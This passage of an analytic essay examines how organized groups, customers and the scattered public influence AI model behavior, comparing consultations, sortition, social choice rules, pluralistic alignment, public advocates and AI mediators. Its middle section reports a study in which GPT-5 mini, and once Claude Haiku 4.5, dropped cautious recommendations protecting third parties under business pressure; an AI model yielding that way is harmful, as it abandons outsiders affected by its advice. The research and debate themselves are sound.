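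| Exercise | Participants | Who set the questions | Reported effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Organizers and participants | A research model, one principle for Claude 3 |
| Meta's first forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people from four countries | Meta and Stanford | Memory feature consistent with the result |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
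| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Anthropic | No specific change |
| Anthropic's national survey, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Anthropic | No specific change |

Ajmani and colleagues discuss "participation washing," a term for consultation that looks inclusive but gives participants no real influence. The first OpenAI and Anthropic exercises in the table each changed at least one rule, so the term would be too harsh for them, but participants could not choose which of their views would count.

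### Which stakeholders models put first

A model can favor some groups over others even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested this by asking two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rank five groups in business decisions: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability (treated as a stakeholder). One version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also gone through alignment training, which here includes learning to follow instructions.

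Park wrote eight scenarios, such as a company that has to cut costs, and gave each group a plausible request. For instance, customers wanted the company to maintain its service, and communities wanted it to avoid local job losses. Each version ranked the groups 50 times per scenario, or 400 times in all.

| Group | Ranked first before alignment training | Ranked first after | Average rank before | Average rank after |
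|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 69% | 28% | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers | 8% | 42% | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Park also converted the rankings into weights that add up to 1. First place earns 5 of the 15 available points, second place earns 4, and so on. Shareholders' average weight fell from about 0.279 to 0.199, while customers' rose from 0.208 to 0.275. Customers gained 0.067 of the 0.080 that shareholders lost, leaving a net gain of 0.013 for the other three groups. Employees also gained, so communities and sustainability together gained less than 0.013, if anything. The rankings stayed about as unequal as before, with a different group on top.

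This pattern resembles the one in Kallina and colleagues' survey, where companies consulted users much more than the public. Raters tend to reward responses that help the person asking, and a model might generalize from that to customers, so the pattern doesn't show that Meta decided to put customers first. The evidence also comes from one small model that Meta released in 2024, and ranking groups in a short story differs from advising a real company.

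Park's other experiment gave models, including commercial ones, 20 business dilemmas, then added pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy or demands from shareholders, to see whether they would drop their original, more cautious recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did so in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one. Seven of GPT-5 mini's reversals, and Claude's single reversal, came from the three dilemmas about the welfare of third parties. Neither model reversed itself on physical safety or honesty. Three dilemmas are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that a business customer can more easily talk a model out of protecting outsiders than out of telling the truth.

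### Influence without a license or a strike

Organized groups have much less bargaining power over model behavior than over licensing. Nobody owns the right to decide how Claude talks about religion, so no church can license it to Anthropic. A psychologists' association can't call a strike at OpenAI. Such groups can offer expertise and perhaps some credibility with the public.

Developers do consult outside experts. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, mostly researchers and clinicians, and it also gets advice from a network of physicians. It showed the American Psychological Association a draft of its rules for users under 18 before publishing them that December. Anthropic has worked with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should respond to people in crisis. These experts can improve a policy, but OpenAI said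 when it announced the council that it remained responsible for its decisions.

Expertise alone doesn't explain when developers act. Psychologists had studied adolescents long before OpenAI published its rules for teenagers, which came four months after the Raines' lawsuit and the attorneys general's first warnings. The lawsuit and the warnings probably did more than the experts to make the rules urgent, though the experts helped with their content.

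Religious groups got attention without any comparable threat. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the talks "might inform" Claude's constitution and training, which commits it to very little. One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, did lead to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

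Organized groups have an advantage partly because they are easy to find. Anthropic can invite a bishop to comment on a draft, but no one represents all the people a chatbot might discuss or negotiate against. Record labels have a similar advantage in licensing.

Developers have nevertheless consulted scattered people more about how models should behave than about licensing. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans without any organization forcing it to, whereas most illustrators never heard from the companies that trained on their pictures. A survey costs much less than a license for millions of works, and it doesn't oblige the developer to act on the answers.

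Real control over a model's behavior goes mainly to paying customers, which fits the commercial explanation better than the organizational one. A freelance programmer who builds an app on OpenAI's models has the same place in the chain of command as a bank with 100,000 employees. The bank may be able to negotiate a special contract, but both can give the model instructions that rank above their users' instructions.

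## Ways to represent people who cannot organize

People who have no lawsuit to bring and no license or contract to offer depend on a developer to ask for their views and act on them. Several designs could give them more influence, but it isn't obvious that they should have more.

### Is it wrong to favor organized groups?

Some favoritism toward organized groups is harmless. A record label has a right to charge for recordings it owns, and a developer has to negotiate with someone who can sign an agreement. The harder question is whether organized groups should also have more say in decisions that affect everyone, such as what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

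Pluralists, who see democratic politics mainly as competition among groups, have an argument for giving organized groups more weight. A vote counts the same whether the voter's preference is mild or desperate. Organizing takes time and money, so people who do it probably care a lot, and their effort is harder to fake than an angry survey answer.

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that organizing mostly shows who has resources. He thought organized groups represented a narrow and mainly wealthy part of the public, and joked that the pluralists' heavenly chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent." According to Boston College, *The Unheavenly Chorus*, by Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, takes its title from that line. The book combined evidence about individuals and Washington organizations, and found that the class bias was extensive and persistent.

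An example with invented numbers shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a rule would give 50 organized people 10 units of benefit each and take 1 unit from each of 950 other people. The developer holds an open consultation, and 80 percent of the organized people respond, but only 1 percent of the others do. The table compares this harmful rule with a beneficial one that takes only 0.4 units from each of the 950.

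| | Harmful rule | Beneficial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Loss to the 950 | 950 | 380 |
| Net effect | −450 | +120 |
| Answers to the consultation | 40 for, about 10 against | 40 for, about 10 against |
| Vote of all 1,000 people | 50 for, 950 against | 50 for, 950 against |

The consultation favors both rules and a vote rejects both, so each method gets one wrong. Asking respondents how strongly they feel would not correct the consultation's error. On the harmful rule, the responses would show 400 units of gain and about 10 of loss, because most of the people who lose never answered. A good method therefore has to survey a fair cross-section of people and measure how much they care.

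It is easy to mistake the silence of the 950 for consent. If answering takes effort worth 2 units, someone who stands to lose 1 unit has no reason to answer, even though the group stands to lose 950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy reports a widespread view that most classical theories of democracy expect too much of ordinary citizens. If that view is right, it would be unfair to treat people's failure to follow AI policy as consent.

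Written submissions also don't reliably show how much the people who sent them care. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined 348 responses to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, each with both survey answers and a written submission. A language model scored the concern in each text, and its scores had almost no correlation with the same respondent's survey answer on safety (0.03) and only a weak one on rights (0.18). Business associations expressed more concern about AI's risks in their submissions than in the survey. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the model scored how prominent a worry was in the text, while the survey measured how strong it was. Still, a developer that used the texts to judge how strongly people felt would often be wrong.

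Organizing everyone might not solve the problem either. *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), argues that equally powerful groups will go on exploiting one another. Suppose the 1,000 people form 20 groups of 50, and each group wins a harmful rule that gives each of its members 10 units and costs everyone else 1 unit each. Each person gains 10 units from their own group's rule and loses 19 from the other groups' rules, ending up 9 units worse off.

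Buchanan and Tullock suggested making the people who benefit from a decision bear its costs. Under the beneficial rule, each of the 50 could pay 7.6 units to compensate the 950 in full and still keep 2.4. Under the harmful rule, each would have to pay 19 units for a gain of 10, so they would drop it. Requiring compensation would therefore stop only the harmful rule, but someone must measure the losses and find everyone who suffered them.

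Other designs try to improve the decision itself. Four questions help in comparing them:

- Does the design reveal what people want, including people who would never have volunteered?
- Does it take account of how much they care?
- Can an organized group, or the developer itself, capture it?
- Must the developer obey the result?

### Random selection with deliberation

Sortition, or picking people at random, is one way to hear from those who don't volunteer. A citizens' assembly invites a random sample of the public, balances it by characteristics such as age and region, gives members time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after similar discussions.

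*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses these methods in terms of the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't make anyone study the question, while an assembly provides equality and deliberation but leaves nearly everyone out.

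Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is probably the best-known success. Its 99 randomly chosen members heard expert evidence on abortion and recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban. About two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. A small group that spends months on a subject can drift away from public opinion, but the result suggests that these members had not drifted far.

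Discussion can reveal how much each member has at stake, because someone who would lose a livelihood can explain this to someone who would lose a minor convenience. But a small sample may contain too few people with a lot at stake. Suppose an assembly of 100 considered the beneficial rule, and every member honestly reported their gain or loss. The average assembly would include five of the 50 people who gain, and would approve the rule. But about 24 percent of random samples would include three or fewer, and would reject it. The organizers could fix this by reserving five places, if they knew in advance who would gain.

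An interest group can't easily pack a random sample, but it can lobby over which experts speak and what the briefing material says. People can also refuse an invitation, and those with young children or two jobs may refuse more often unless the organizers pay them well. A developer that runs the assembly can avoid awkward questions, as Meta could have when it chose the subject of its community forums.

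### Rules for combining preferences

Deliberation often ends in disagreement, and most people who give feedback on AI models never meet. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should apply this theory deliberately, because training on human feedback already combines preferences in a way that is hard to see.

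The choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
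- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two answers at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which is a cycle. The rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, so B wins.

No rule for combining people's rankings into a group choice is perfect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that the group's choice between A and B should not depend on what people think of C.

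Developers who train a reward model on raters' comparisons are using something close to a Borda count, whether or not they mean to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This tends to favor inoffensive answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

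It also makes the result depend on near-copies. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. Someone then adds a slightly worse version of B, which every rater ranks just below the original. In a Borda count, A now gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. The developer, who normally supplies the answers, could tilt the result this way unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

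Simple comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If people pick whichever option is better for them, the harmful and beneficial rules each get 50 votes out of 1,000, and no way of counting those votes can distinguish the two. But according to Halpern and colleagues, several studies have shown that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or for the best of three answers, provides enough information to account for strong preferences. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

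But asking people how much they care invites them to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine one rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two who think it deserves 6. The average is 5. By reporting 0, the first rater can pull it down to 4, closer to their own view. The median prevents this, since it stays at 6 either way, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Among the 1,000 people in the consultation example, the median person loses slightly from the beneficial rule, so a developer that followed the median would reject it.

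A partial solution is to give everyone the same number of points to spread over many decisions, so that people who exaggerate how much they care about one decision have fewer points left for the rest. An organized group could still tell its members how to spend their points, or create fake accounts. Developers can limit both problems by recruiting verified people at random instead of letting anyone vote.

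### Keeping several viewpoints

A country needs one abortion law, but a chatbot doesn't need one answer to every question about abortion. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to preserve several viewpoints in a model instead of training it toward a single average. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this:

- The model lists a few answers that together represent what most people think.
- The developer trains a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar views.
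- The model varies its answers in proportion to people's preferences.
- The model adapts to each user.

If raters prefer blunt answers to gentle ones by 70 to 30, ordinary training could make blunt answers thousands of times more likely than gentle ones. A model that matched the raters' split would give gentle answers 30% of the time, though not necessarily to the users who wanted them.

A related method, the maximal lottery, is useful when majorities form a cycle. It picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other mixture would beat on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 voters, it picks B about 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee for people's total welfare when raters choose reliably and each makes one comparison. The worst case for standard training is at least about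 twice as bad. These results come from idealized models, so they give a reason to test the method in real products but don't show that users would prefer it.

Pluralistic alignment does less for people who never use the model. If Claude adapts to a landlord's values, the tenant negotiating with that landlord may be worse off. Some decisions also can't vary by user. A developer either trains on an illustrator's pictures or leaves them out, and a rule against helping to build weapons would be pointless if it applied only to users who agreed with it. Halpern and colleagues mention a further risk, that a model which adapts to each user will show them only information that suits their existing views.

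The developer usually decides which viewpoints deserve to be represented. An organized religion could ask for a model that reflects its teaching and point to its doctrine. People who share an outlook but have never named it might not appear in the data as a group.

### A funded public advocate

Another approach is to give scattered people an organization they don't have to build. Many US states fund consumer advocates who represent households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A similar office for AI could comment on developers' rules, commission research, and complain to regulators or sue. In a footnote, Conitzer and colleagues make the related suggestion that small children and animals may need "dedicated others" to speak for them.

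Funding the office with a levy could avoid the free-rider problem. Charging an AI company 20 cents a year for each of 100 million users would raise $20 million, the same as the invented cost of the freelancers' lawsuit. An advocate would also become a repeat player in Galanter's sense, with staff who remember the last dispute. Class-action lawyers do some of this work for past copying, and collective licenses may do some of it for future uses. But neither helps people with complaints unrelated to copyright, such as a tenant dealing with a landlord's chatbot.

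An advocate doesn't automatically know what people want. Parents and teenagers disagree about chatbots, and some musicians want to license their work while others want to keep it out of AI. The office would need surveys or a citizens' assembly to guide it. It could assess how much people stand to lose better than a consultation does, because its staff could investigate whether each of the 950 people would lose 1 unit or 0.4, without waiting for them to write in.

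The biggest worry is that developers would capture the office. They have strong reasons to lobby over who runs it, and its staff might hope to work for them later. A fixed levy would at least make it harder for a hostile government to cut the office's funding. The office would also be easy to ignore unless it had a legal right to see documents and get answers. State attorneys general have been effective partly because they have such powers.

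### AI mediators and AI representatives

Deliberation is expensive because it uses up people's time, and AI might reduce the cost. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with a small group as follows:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
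2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The group sees the drafts that come out on top.
4. Members rank those drafts and criticize the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of people acting as mediators 56 percent of the time, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Groups also disagreed less afterwards, unlike those that held discussions without a mediator. The results were similar in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

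The 56 percent preference for the AI's statements over those of human mediators is modest, and the AI was not significantly better at including minority positions. Its speed and scale are more important advantages, but the groups had at most five members, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement written for thousands might be short and bland. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. This could lose small minorities' concerns early. If 5 percent of people share an unusual concern and sit at random, about 60 percent of the tables will have nobody to raise it.

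To discourage exaggeration, the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of strength of feeling, so it would have difficulty distinguishing the harmful rule from the beneficial one. Participants can still misstate their opinions to shift the result, and an organized group could coordinate this. The model's predictions may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

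Other critics doubt that common ground is the right goal. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants never talk to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. This matters when interests conflict. For instance, a statement that AI companies should pay for music would leave out the dispute between labels and musicians over who gets the money.

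Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. If such representatives raised the response rate to 80 percent among the 950, the consultation would receive responses from 760 opponents instead of about 10. That would stop the harmful rule, but it would also stop the beneficial one unless the representatives reported honestly how much each person stood to lose.

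Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system that would generate many answers to each user's question, predict how a representative sample of the public would rate them, and return the one with the best predicted ratings. People wouldn't need to take part each time, but those in the sample might never learn what the model had predicted on their behalf, so they could not object to mistakes. If the developer also built the model that predicts the ratings, it could influence both the answers and how they are rated.

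### Making the answer count

The table applies the four questions to each design as it would work without a new law or contract.

| Design | Reveals what people want? | Weighs intensity? | Main route to capture | Must the developer obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection with deliberation | Yes, for those who accept | Partly, through discussion | Choice of questions and experts | No |
| Social choice rules | Only for those asked | Only with richer questions | Choice of options, coordinated votes | No |
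| Several viewpoints | Mostly for users and raters | Partly | Choice of which views to include | No |
| Public advocate | Only with surveys or an assembly | Yes, if it investigates | Appointments and funding | No |
| AI mediators and representatives | Yes, if the predictions are accurate | Not with rankings alone | Control of the AI, false opinions | No |

A serious objection, based on the last column, is that giving people a voice changes little without enforcement. A developer could hold a fair assembly, use an excellent rule to combine the votes, and then do what it had planned all along, which would be participation washing. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the ten experiments that OpenAI funded in 2023 and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry. An independent process would make it harder for a company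 to choose only convenient questions, but the company could still ignore the answers.

Nonbinding advice can have some effect. OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after consulting the public, and journalists and regulators can compare a published recommendation with the company's decision. But this influence is weakest when the public wants something costly to the company, when enforcement is most needed.

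A law could require large developers to put certain questions to an independent assembly, and then either adopt its recommendations or, within 90 days, publish reasons for refusing. A public advocate could sue a company that did neither. This would fit LaCroix's argument in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that alignment is a problem of governance, which depends on institutions that let affected communities contest decisions. Such a law would be hard to pass over developers' objections, though Trumbull's research gives some reason for hope.

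A developer could also bind itself by contract. It might promise an independent foundation that for three years it will follow an assembly's decisions on chatbots for teenagers, and that it will pay a fixed sum for each breach. The sum has to be large enough to deter the company. If ignoring the assembly were worth $50 million, a $10 million penalty would not be enough. Such a contract works because the foundation serves as an organization for scattered people. The foundation therefore has to be willing to sue, which is doubtful if the developer funds it.

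Affected people have helped to rewrite an important algorithm before. In the early 2000s, patients and others objected that the US system for allocating donated kidneys might treat old people and some demographic groups unfairly. Tessler and colleagues describe how repeated public consultations with patients, experts and advocates led to a new formula with ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. AI developers now release new models every few months, so an assembly would have to set lasting principles instead of reviewing each release. Developers would also need some freedom to fix dangerous behavior immediately and explain themselves later.

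A badly designed process also does more harm when its results are enforced. A developer can still adopt the beneficial rule after 950 people vote against it, but only if the vote isn't binding. A government or developer would be wise to run any of these methods several times as advice before making it binding, and check whether it identifies small groups with a great deal to lose.
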